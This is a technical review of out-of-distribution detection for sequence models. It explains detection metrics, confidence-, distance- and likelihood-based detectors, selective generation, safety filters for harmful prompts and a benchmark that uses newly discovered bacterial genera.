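# Detecting out-of-distribution sequences and locating the tokens that cause failure

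## What it means for a sequence to be out of distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the data a machine-learning model learned from, and in-distribution if it comes from the same source as that data. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising OOD inputs. It matters because most models return an answer to any input, often with high confidence even when the input resembles nothing in their training data. Much of the early work dealt with images. A typical test checked whether a detector could pick out pictures of house numbers given to a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. A model reads a sequence, such as text, DNA or a protein, as a row of tokens. In text, a token is a word or piece of a word; in DNA, it is a base or short group of bases; in a protein, it is an amino acid.

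A model can produce output unrelated to its input when that input is out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summarising model that was fine-tuned on BBC news articles and then given articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One article was about a man in Kansas City who fled from the police and crashed his car into a bridge, and another was about a potato crisp in the shape of a skull. The model summarised both as "All images are copyrighted." Human raters gave both summaries the lowest mark on the scale, and the paper describes the failure as a common one.

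The other case comes from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It studies classifiers that read a short fragment of DNA and identify the bacterium it came from, which could help doctors diagnose blood infections. The classifier had labels for ten genera (a genus is a group of related species), including Salmonella and Streptococcus. Biologists keep finding new genera, and the paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. The classifier can only choose among its ten labels, so it misidentifies every fragment from a new genus.

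### Two definitions

A good summary of the creek story existed but the model failed to find it, whereas the fragment from a new genus had no right answer available. The literature has two definitions of OOD that reflect this difference.

One definition is based on density. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a sequence x as OOD if p(x) < ε, where p(x) is the probability that the training source produces x and ε is a small threshold. This definition doesn't use labels, so it suits summarising and translation, where there are no classes.

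Under the other definition, an input is OOD when its true class is not among the K classes in the training data. The bacteria study uses this definition, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in different terms. In semantic shift, new categories appear. In non-semantic shift, the domain or style changes but the categories do not. The survey deals mainly with semantic shift.

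The same input can be OOD under one definition and in-distribution under another. Suppose a DNA fragment from a new genus lies in a gene that is identical in Salmonella. The fragment is OOD by class but in-distribution by density, because the training source produces the same sequence. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that different bacteria may share gene regions, but ignore the effect because it is rare between genera.

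In practice the disagreement is wider, because p(x) is unknown and a detector has to estimate it with a fitted model. The estimate in the bacteria study depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of a fragment's bases that are G or C. A fragment from an unknown genus could therefore get a higher probability than one from a known genus because of its composition alone. The opposite disagreement could also occur. A film review in medieval verse would have a very low density among modern reviews, but its class, positive or negative, would still be one the classifier was trained on.

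Both definitions also assume that the training source is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out that this source is hard to specify for a large language model trained on much of the public web. Its experiments avoid the problem by using a small model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 with almost no spelling mistakes, and adding typos to the test stories. These typos are OOD by construction for the small model, though they would not be for a commercial chatbot.

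### Unfamiliar, wrong, and wrong because of a token

Evidence that an input is unfamiliar is only weak evidence that the output is wrong, and the reverse is also true. In the summarising study, raters scored 100 summaries from each source on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 0.376 for chat dialogues. One of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, about a Scottish football manager's list of transfer targets, got a clear and accurate one-sentence summary that scored 0.8. Output is therefore worse on average for inputs further from the training data, but discarding every summary of a CNN article would also discard many sound ones.

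Accuracy figures for question answering and similar tasks also show that a model can answer most out-of-distribution inputs correctly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a language model's accuracy before and after ten kinds of shift. Typos lowered it from 96% to 80% on one task, and longer inputs lowered it from 97% to 96% on another. Rephrasing the question templates caused the largest drop, from 98% to 71%. The model also made errors on in-distribution inputs. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its accuracy was only 65% before any shift, and a perfect OOD detector would flag none of those errors. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish OOD detection from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers to in-distribution inputs, and from selective classification, in which a model declines to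 answer when its confidence is too low.

The claim that a particular token caused the wrong output is stronger than either of these. In an invented example where each word is one token, a classifier labels the review "Oyelaran's debut is a trimuph" as negative. Correcting the typo to "triumph" changes the label to positive, which is right. The label stays negative if the surname is changed to "Smith" and the typo is left in. Both tokens may be rare in the training data, and a detector might flag both, but only the typo causes the error.

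This suggests a definition by replacement. A failure-causing token is a token whose replacement by an ordinary alternative turns a wrong output into a right one. An unusual token, by contrast, is one that looks improbable in its place, whether or not it has any effect on the output. The definition by replacement needs two qualifications:

- The replacement must leave the right answer as it was. Putting "disaster" in place of "trimuph" would also make the label correct, but only by turning the review into a negative one.
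- Sometimes no single token qualifies. If a review contains two typos and either is enough to mislead the classifier, then correcting one changes nothing, and only the pair has the property.

Localisation, or identifying positions in an input, can therefore mean finding the tokens that are unusual or finding the tokens that cause a failure. A claim to have localised something is hard to assess without knowing which is meant.

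Some recent work uses similar terms for tokens that the model writes rather than reads. In *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which concerns the repair of code-writing models, a "failing token" is a token of the answer that the model predicts wrongly or by too narrow a margin. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies mathematical reasoning and identifies generated tokens after which the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer drops sharply. Finding such tokens shows where an output goes wrong, but not which part of the input, if any, caused the error.

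### Scores, thresholds and metrics

Nearly all detectors produce a score that rises (or in some papers falls) as the input becomes less familiar. The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a summariser was trained on BBC articles, and a detector scores ten new articles for it, six from the BBC and four from CNN, with higher scores for less familiar articles.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
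|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | BBC | BBC | BBC | BBC | BBC | CNN | CNN | BBC | CNN | CNN |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD item scores as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution item. Pairing each BBC article with each CNN article gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and the CNN article scores higher in 22 of them. In the other two, CNN articles scoring 6 and 7 are paired with a BBC article scoring 8. AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

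FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. With six BBC articles, 95% in effect means all six, so everything up to a score of 8 has to pass. The CNN articles that score 6 and 7 also pass, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%. The same detector looks good on AUROC but mediocre on FPR95. The two metrics can diverge more sharply in real results. For one distance-based detector on BBC against CNN and Daily Mail articles, Hofmann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.69, well above guessing, but an FPR95 of 92%.

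AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also accounts for false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from the most unfamiliar article and average the precision at each CNN article. In the example, the precision values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.89. The chance level is the share of OOD items in the test, here 0.4.

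Replacing each BBC article with ten that have the same score makes OOD inputs rarer, with 60 BBC articles and still only four from CNN. AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, but AUPRC falls from 0.89 to 0.63. Ten BBC articles instead of one now score 8, above two of the CNN articles, so catching all four CNN articles means accepting ten false alarms. This difference between the metrics matters in practice because OOD inputs may be far rarer in deployment than in a test with equal halves.

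Papers differ in which class they call positive, so readers need to check this before comparing results. According to Lang and colleagues, in-distribution inputs usually count as positive, and the account of FPR95 above follows that convention. Ren and colleagues, in the summarising study, count OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same either way if the direction of the score is also reversed, but the other metrics can change. If OOD is positive, a "false positive" is a BBC article that is flagged as OOD, and a 95% true positive rate requires catching all four CNN articles. That means flagging every article that scores 6 or higher, including one of the six BBC articles, so the ten scores that gave an FPR95 of 50% now give 17%. AUPRC likewise changes from 0.89 to 0.96 if the BBC articles are positive, and its chance level changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Some papers also use a true positive rate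 other than 95%. The bacteria study, for example, reports the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%.

None of these metrics measures whether the model's output was correct. One detector in the summarising study separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.997, although the raters saw only a modest difference between the summaries.

### How sequences differ from images

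Several detectors for text began as detectors for images, and some of their steps have no direct counterpart for sequences. For example, the image detector ODIN changes an input's pixel values slightly before scoring it. Ren and colleagues could not do the same with DNA, because there are no intermediate values between bases such as A and C. They instead applied the small change inside the network, to the values that enter its last layer.

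Tokens are discrete, so changing one means replacing it with another. This can help in making artificial OOD examples. Lang and colleagues note that replacing phrases in ordinary sentences can produce high-quality ones, given careful filtering, whereas adding noise to pixels has had limited success. But it also means that searching through possible changes takes a lot of computation. A fragment of 250 bases has 750 variants that differ in one base and about 280,000 that differ in two. For English text, a model may have tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each position, so trying every two-token change is impractical.

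Sequences also vary in length, while image classifiers commonly receive pictures of one fixed size. If a score is summed over the tokens, a long input may look strange merely because it is long. If the score is an average, one very odd token among 500 barely changes it. The typos in *At the Edge of Understanding* did not change the length of each text, so length could not account for the result.

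Order and context also matter. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a detector that only counted words would treat them as the same input. In a conversation, a reply such as "the second one, please" may or may not make sense depending on what came before. The output is often a sequence too. A summariser writes one token at a time, and each choice affects the next. Ren and colleagues argue that an early error can therefore affect everything that follows.

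Finally, a single token can reverse the right answer. Inserting "not" into "the treatment is safe" reverses its meaning, even though "not" is one of the most common words in English and doesn't look unfamiliar. In DNA, changing a single base from A to T in the gene for one chain of haemoglobin replaces one of the chain's 146 amino acids, and a person who inherits that change from both parents has sickle-cell disease. A single pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows as much. A score that combines all the tokens in a sequence may barely reflect the one that decides the answer.

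### Four views and three questions

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four ways. Some give the whole input a single score, which they consider enough to tell whether the sequence resembles the training data. Others also produce a single score but base it on evidence about individual tokens, because an average over the sequence can hide a few unusual ones. A third group flags the unusual tokens themselves, so that a person can see where the input differs from the training data. A fourth group changes the input and runs the model again, on the view that only this can show which tokens cause a failure.

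They differ on three questions. The first is whether a score for the whole input measures the risk of failure or properties such as topic, style and length, which may have little to do with that risk. The second is whether the tokens that look unusual are the ones that make the output wrong. The third is how to tell whether a method has identified the right position in the input.

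## One score from the model's confidence or from distances

The main argument for scoring the whole input is that one number is enough for a decision such as whether a news site should show or withhold an automatic summary of an article. The score usually takes little extra computation because it reuses values that the model already computes. It also needs no token labels, which people would disagree about for many texts. A reader who sees no summary also has little use for knowing which word caused it to be withheld.

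### Detectors built for image classifiers

A classifier with K classes computes a number called a logit for each class. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k for input x, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The simplest detector uses the largest of these K values, the maximum softmax probability. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced it as a baseline in 2016. The idea is that a classifier spreads its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar, so a low maximum suggests an OOD input. A text classifier can use this score unchanged, but a summariser or translator chooses a token at every step, and the closest equivalent is perplexity. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over the sequence.

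ODIN, from 2017, adds two steps. It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With a large T, the score depends mostly on how far the top logit stands above the average logit, and less on how far it stands above its closest rival. ODIN also changes the input slightly, in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class ŷ:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_T(ŷ | x))

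Here p_T is the softmax with temperature T and ε is a small number. This change tends to raise the model's confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. The temperature can also be used with text, but the change has to be made at an internal layer instead of the input, as in the bacteria study.

The energy score uses the logits without turning them into probabilities:

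E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T)

Familiar inputs should have lower energy. Suppose T is 1 and a three-class classifier gives one review the logits 10, 5 and 0, and another the logits 2, −3 and −8. The maximum softmax probability is 0.993 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy is about −10 for the first review and −2 for the second. If familiar reviews usually get large logits, energy can detect an unusual review that the maximum softmax probability misses. The energy score works unchanged for a text classifier, but a text generator produces new logits at every step, so its designer has to decide how to combine the energies.

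Distance-based detectors look at the embedding, the vector by which a model represents an input internally. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the training embeddings of each class. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance from an input's embedding z to the nearest class:

M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The vector μ_c is the mean of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The score is strictly the squared distance, but the ranking is the same. Suppose a single class in two dimensions has a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. A point 10 units to the right of the mean scores 1. A point 5 units above the mean is closer in ordinary distance but scores 25, because the data vary much less vertically.

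Applying this method to text requires two changes. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, produces one embedding per token, so the detector has to pool them into a single vector, for example by averaging. Models that generate text have no classes, so the detector has to use one mean for all the training data instead of a mean for each class.

The nearest-neighbour detector needs the same pooling but assumes nothing about the shape of the data. It measures the distance from z to the k-th closest training embedding, so it must store training embeddings and search them for every input.

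Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the training of the classifier instead. Alongside its ordinary examples, the classifier sees auxiliary outliers from some other dataset, and training minimises

−log p(y | x) + λ · H(u, p(· | x_out))

where u gives every class the same probability, H is the cross-entropy between u and the model's prediction, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises the classifier for being confident about an outlier. For text, the outliers can be passages from another corpus or sentences with some phrases replaced. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, object that someone has to anticipate the outliers, so the method can fail on threats that nobody foresaw.

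### Embeddings from pretrained transformers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues reported in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) that transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text detected OOD text better than older architectures, many of which often did worse than chance. Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) studied dialogue systems, which should reject requests they aren't built to handle. They found that Mahalanobis distance on transformer embeddings beat the other scores they compared, and that fine-tuning the transformer on in-distribution requests helped.

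Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found that RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, was a "near perfect" detector without fine-tuning when the OOD text came from another domain. This may be because, as Ganguly and colleagues describe, a pretrained model places each domain in a clean cluster, while fine-tuning for a task breaks the clusters up and lets unfamiliar inputs land in the gaps.

Other pretrained models do less well. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) tested BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based. The in-distribution texts were political and entertainment news, and one of the OOD sets was film reviews. The paper represented each text by the embedding of a special token that BERT places at the start. Without fine-tuning, nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.68 and Mahalanobis distance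 0.80. Even with Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 was 70%, so most of the reviews were accepted as news. BERT's creators had warned that, before fine-tuning, this embedding is not a meaningful summary of a sentence.

Pollano and colleagues then replaced the embedding with features of BERT's attention maps, the tables of weights that relate each token to the others. AUROC rose to 0.94 with either distance, so the choice of vector mattered more than the choice of distance in this test. However, these features did poorly on news from similar sources.

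### Distances for models that write text

The summarising study by Ren and colleagues adapted distance scores to models without classes. Besides the BBC summariser, it covered an English-French translation model. Both have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The input embedding is the average of the encoder's final vectors h_i over the L tokens of the input:

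z = (1/L) Σ_i h_i

The output embedding averages the decoder's vectors in the same way. Averaging can hide a few odd tokens in a long text, but it gives every text a vector of the same size. For the summariser, Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the input embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the embeddings of their reference summaries. The score of a new article or summary is its Mahalanobis distance (MD) from the matching Gaussian.

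On inputs, this distance separated chat dialogues from BBC articles almost perfectly but struggled with CNN and Daily Mail articles. A text can be far from the average BBC article because of features that would make it unusual anywhere. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian:

RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, Σ) − MD(z; μ₀, Σ₀)

The background Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, comes from 10,000 passages of C4, a large collection of web pages. A negative score means that a text fits the BBC articles better than it fits the C4 passages. The relative distance is a form of likelihood ratio, because the Mahalanobis distance is the negative log-probability under a Gaussian, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

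For the output version, the background consists of summaries that the model wrote for web pages, so those pages do not need human-written summaries. Using the model's summaries may also sharpen the contrast, because its summaries of unfamiliar pages contain more flaws than the reference summaries of BBC articles.

The study also trained a logistic regression classifier to tell BBC embeddings from web embeddings. Like outlier exposure, this classifier learns from auxiliary data, but it does not change the summariser. The AUROC of each score against BBC articles was as follows.

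| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.651 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.828 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression, input | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model tended to be more confident about its summaries of them than about those of BBC articles. This may be partly because a stock sentence such as "All images are copyrighted" is easy to predict once the model has begun it.

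The translation results support the same conclusion. For texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343, and the relative distance on inputs had an AUROC of 0.959. Legal texts were the exception. The relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389 on them, and no score exceeded about 0.5. Almost half of their distinct words also occurred in the training data, a larger share than for any other test set. The model also translated them well, so a detector that flagged them would have withheld good translations.

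### Deciding when to abstain

The logistic regression had the best AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it gave them about the same scores as chat dialogues. The relative distance scored them between BBC articles and dialogues. This ranking is more useful for deciding when to abstain, since many summaries of CNN articles are good.

Ren and colleagues use the term selective generation for predicting the quality of each output and withholding the worst. They compared scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a score ranks every pair of outputs in the same order as the quality ratings, and around 0 when the two are unrelated. Perplexity had a τ of 0.256 with human ratings for summaries of BBC articles, but only 0.068 for summaries of chat dialogues, so the model's confidence predicted quality much less well on the least familiar inputs.

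The relative distance on outputs had the opposite strengths. Its τ was only 0.053 among BBC articles but 0.385 across all sources together. It helped identify the sources likely to produce bad summaries, but it was almost no help in finding the bad summaries of BBC articles.

The study therefore added the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance. An article at the 40th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance would score 130, so the system would withhold its summary before that of an article at the 60th percentile for both, which would score 120. Across all sources, this raised τ to 0.415, from 0.300 for perplexity alone. A linear regression on perplexity and both distances reached 0.422. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.42 means that the score ranks about 71% of pairs in the same order as the raters, so the system would still withhold some good summaries and show some bad ones.

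The system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. It withheld almost none of the summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it had withheld 30% of all summaries. Distance was less useful in translation, where it beat perplexity on its own only when the system withheld more than about 65% of outputs. The combined score did better than distance or perplexity alone at almost every withholding rate.

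### Harmful prompts as unfamiliar inputs

Safety filters for chatbots also accept or reject a whole input. Most are classifiers trained on known kinds of harmful prompt. Ganguly and colleagues instead treat safe prompts as the in-distribution data and everything else as suspect. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 prompts in public collections of instructions and conversations, with no examples labelled as harmful.

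T3 uses nearest neighbours to score a prompt. Around each safe prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. It then checks whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and counts how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, and checks whether any safe prompts fall inside and what share of them do. T3 computes these four numbers with each of three embedding models. A density model or a one-class classifier, fitted only to safe prompts, turns the twelve numbers into one score.

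The paper's FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the better version of T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. The paper reports this as a 37-fold reduction, measured against DuoGuard, a filter that flagged 75%. The reduction is about 26-fold compared with two other filters in the same test, which flagged 52% and 53%. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Google's Perspective API did slightly better than T3, flagging 14% of safe prompts compared with T3's 17%.

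Simpler detectors performed poorly. On the toxicity collections, nearest neighbours had AUROCs of about 0.77 to 0.84 but flagged more than 80% of safe prompts. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so it usually rated the harmful requests as more typical than the safe ones. T3 flagged 16% to 17% of safe prompts on AdvBench, but 78% to 88% on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful prompts.

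These results depend heavily on the test set-up. Constructing the balls around new prompts requires other test prompts as neighbours, so a filter that screens prompts one at a time can't do it unless it keeps earlier prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measurements that use these balls, FPR95 on four collections rose from below 2% to between 21% and 35%. Results also changed with the embedding model. In a rerun with a larger embedding model, the version of T3 that had flagged 2% of safe prompts on OffensEval flagged 41%.

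The safe and harmful prompts also came from different datasets, so a detector can do well on OffensEval by telling tweets from instructions, without recognising harm. In one experiment, both kinds of text came from the same dataset, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, and T3 did no better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this result to the data, because many of the preferred answers also contain toxic text.

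They offer a counterexample of 46 harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, which T3 distinguished from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. But the safe prompts again came from a separate collection. The evidence therefore better supports T3 as a test of whether a prompt resembles a chosen collection than as a test of whether it is harmful.

Checking the text with this method every 20 words during generation added only 1.5% to 6% to the running time, although the test used a very small language model.

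### Wrong answers and the geometry of the next token

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies out-of-distribution detectors designed for images to a language model's choice of each output token. The last layer of a language model is a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The logit of token v is w_v·z + b_v, where z is the model's internal vector at that step, and w_v and b_v are the weights and bias for v. The paper compares a language model's false answer to the wrong label a classifier has to give an input from an unknown class.

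One of its two scores, called fDBD, measures how near z is to the point at which the model's top choice would change. For the top token ĉ and an alternative c, that distance is approximately

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

If the two logits differ by 3 and the two weight vectors differ by a length of 2, the distance is 1.5. The score divides each distance by the length of z − μ, where μ is the mean of the training vectors, and averages over the alternatives. The other score, NCI, measures how closely z − μ lines up with the weight vector of the top token:

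NCI(z) = cos(w_ĉ, z − μ) · ‖w_ĉ‖

Low values of either score indicate uncertainty, and the average over all steps gives one score for the answer.

Language models required two changes to fDBD. First, people outside the developer usually can't compute μ, because the training data are secret or too large. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point at which the logits of all tokens vary least, which can be calculated from the weights alone. On a set of common-sense questions, this worked better than an average over sample questions, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.628. Second, vocabularies are very large, and most tokens are irrelevant at any given step. Restricting fDBD to the 1,000 most likely alternatives raised its AUROC on those questions from 0.682 to 0.692.

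On that set and two sets of mathematical problems, this version of fDBD reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 with a small Llama model, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 for perplexity. With a larger Qwen model it reached 0.72 to 0.78. It increased the time per token by about 2% and mostly beat methods that generate several answers and compare them. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long.

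The paper counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, whether or not the question is unfamiliar to the model. Its task is therefore closer to what Lu and colleagues call misclassification detection than to OOD detection. That makes its results more relevant to failure than an AUROC for telling news sources apart, but they are also much lower. Even at an AUROC of 0.78, the score ranks a wrong and a right answer in the wrong order more than one time in five.

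### A limit on false alarms

A detection threshold chosen by trial and error doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of false alarms. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction, a statistical method that can set this limit in advance. They tested it on two medical language models, one for eye care and one for mental health.

This score is based on dropout, switching off some of a network's neurons. The idea is that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly, so its answers there should survive the loss of more neurons. For each question, the method switches off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time and up to 30, until a second language model judges that the answer's meaning has changed. Dropout tolerance is the fraction of the layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the answer, and the OOD score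 α is 1 minus that fraction.

The conformal step compares α with the scores of n in-distribution questions set aside for calibration:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as α + 1) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The method flags a question when p falls below a chosen limit ε. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε. Gupta and colleagues combine p-values from three layers with a formula that preserves this guarantee.

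In tests on the eye-care model, false alarms stayed within the limit throughout. For the mental-health model, they exceeded it at some of the higher values of ε. The paper attributes this to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector could meet it while missing most OOD questions.

The study used questions about COVID-19 and general medical exam questions as OOD inputs. AUROC was 0.83 and 0.91 for the eye-care model, and 0.95 and 0.96 for the mental-health model. The study compared its dropout method only with other versions of that method, so the results do not show whether it beats Mahalanobis distance or perplexity.

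In a single layer of the eye-care model, AUROC on the COVID-19 questions was 0.53 with the raw score and 0.77 with the p-value. This gap is puzzling because converting a score to a p-value keeps the inputs in the same order, apart from ties, so it should barely affect AUROC.

The method can require more than a dozen extra answers per question, so it loses much of the advantage whole-input scores have in needing little computation. Its score also depends on the form of the question. Multiple-choice questions made up about 41% of the questions whose answers changed after the fewest neurons were removed, but only 10% of those whose answers lasted longest. The general exam questions were all multiple-choice, and detection was slightly better on them than on the COVID-19 questions, which had no answer options. Some of that success may therefore come from detecting a question format rather than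 an unfamiliar subject.

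## One score from likelihood, and its test on biological sequences

Another way to score a whole input is to estimate how probable it is. A developer trains a generative model, which learns a probability for every possible input, on in-distribution data, and then flags new inputs to which the model gives a low probability. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994. The method follows from the density-based definition of OOD, p(x) < ε, and it needs no class labels. It also suits sequences. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the log-probability of a sequence of D tokens is a sum of D terms:

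log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_<d)

Here x_<d denotes the tokens before position d. The sum is the log-likelihood of the sequence, which is the negative of its total surprisal.

### Images that are too easy to predict

In 2018, two groups, led by Nalisnick and by Choi, reported that this method can fail badly on images. They trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

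In the bacteria study, Ren and colleagues got the same result with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Its AUROC was 0.095, so when a CIFAR-10 photograph was paired with an SVHN house number, the house number had the higher likelihood about nine times out of ten. The model needed an average of 3.20 bits to encode each colour value in CIFAR-10 and 2.15 in SVHN, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is more than 3,000 bits per image.

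The failure was just as severe for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.089. Ren and colleagues attributed this to the black background, which is easy to predict and fills more of the digit images than the clothing images. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals in the clothing set and mostly 1s in the digit set.

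High likelihood is also a poor guide to what is typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. A normal sequence contains about ten tails. Typicality tests therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Ganguly and colleagues mention these tests as one response to the failure on images, though they say that such methods still struggle with high-dimensional data. A typicality test could detect the images of house numbers, but it can't help if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods, as happened with DNA.

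### New bacteria as a test

The bacteria benchmark imitates the way a classifier goes out of date. Ren and colleagues downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes and divided the genera by year of discovery:

- The ten in-distribution genera were known before 2011.
- Another 60 genera, discovered from 2011 to 2015, serve as OOD data for choosing settings.
- A further 60, discovered from 2016 onwards, serve as OOD data for the final test.

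The in-distribution test data come from the ten known genera, but only from genomes released after the start of 2016, so no genome appears in both training and test. Every fragment is 250 bases long, a common length for sequencing output, so length cannot explain the results. The task is hard because new and known genera are next to each other on the bacterial family tree.

Ren and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one element at a time, as the generative model. It predicted the next base correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but its likelihood separated known from new genera with an AUROC of only 0.626.

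The reason was GC-content, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Fragments with more G and C tended to get higher likelihoods from this model. Such an effect can be large. Suppose a model has learned only composition, and always gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T 0.2 each. A fragment with 175 Gs and Cs then has a log-likelihood about 20 nats (natural-log units) higher than one of the same length with 125, so it is more than 600 million times as probable, whatever order its bases are in. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, so composition carries some information, but it can't distinguish a new genus from a known one with the same composition.

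### Subtracting the background

Ren and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing two models. They assume each input x has a background part, x_B, and a semantic part, x_S. In DNA, the background is general composition, and the semantic part is the patterns characteristic of the known genera. In text, the background might be common words such as "the" and "of".

The derivation begins by assuming that the two parts are independent, so that their log-probabilities add up:

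log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

Let p_θ be the model trained on ordinary in-distribution data and p_θ₀ a background model that has learned only general statistics. The log-likelihood ratio is then

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)
= [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)]

The other assumption is that both models fit the background equally well. The first bracket is then close to zero, which leaves

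LLR(x) ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)

A high ratio means the input contains patterns that the main model learned and the background model did not. A low ratio suggests an OOD input. There is no need to identify the background positions, because their terms cancel wherever they occur.

Both assumptions are simplifications. An autoregressive model predicts each base from all the bases before it, so the probability of a base in a characteristic pattern depends partly on the surrounding background. The cancellation also fails if one model captures composition better than the other, and some effect of GC-content then remains.

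The background model has the same architecture as the main one but is trained on randomly altered sequences. The procedure picks each position with probability μ and replaces its base with a random one, much like a mutation. At a rate of 10%, a pattern of ten bases stays intact only about 35% of the time. Composition hardly changes, since a fragment that is 60% G and C would still be about 59% on average. The background model can therefore learn composition but has much less chance to learn the patterns.

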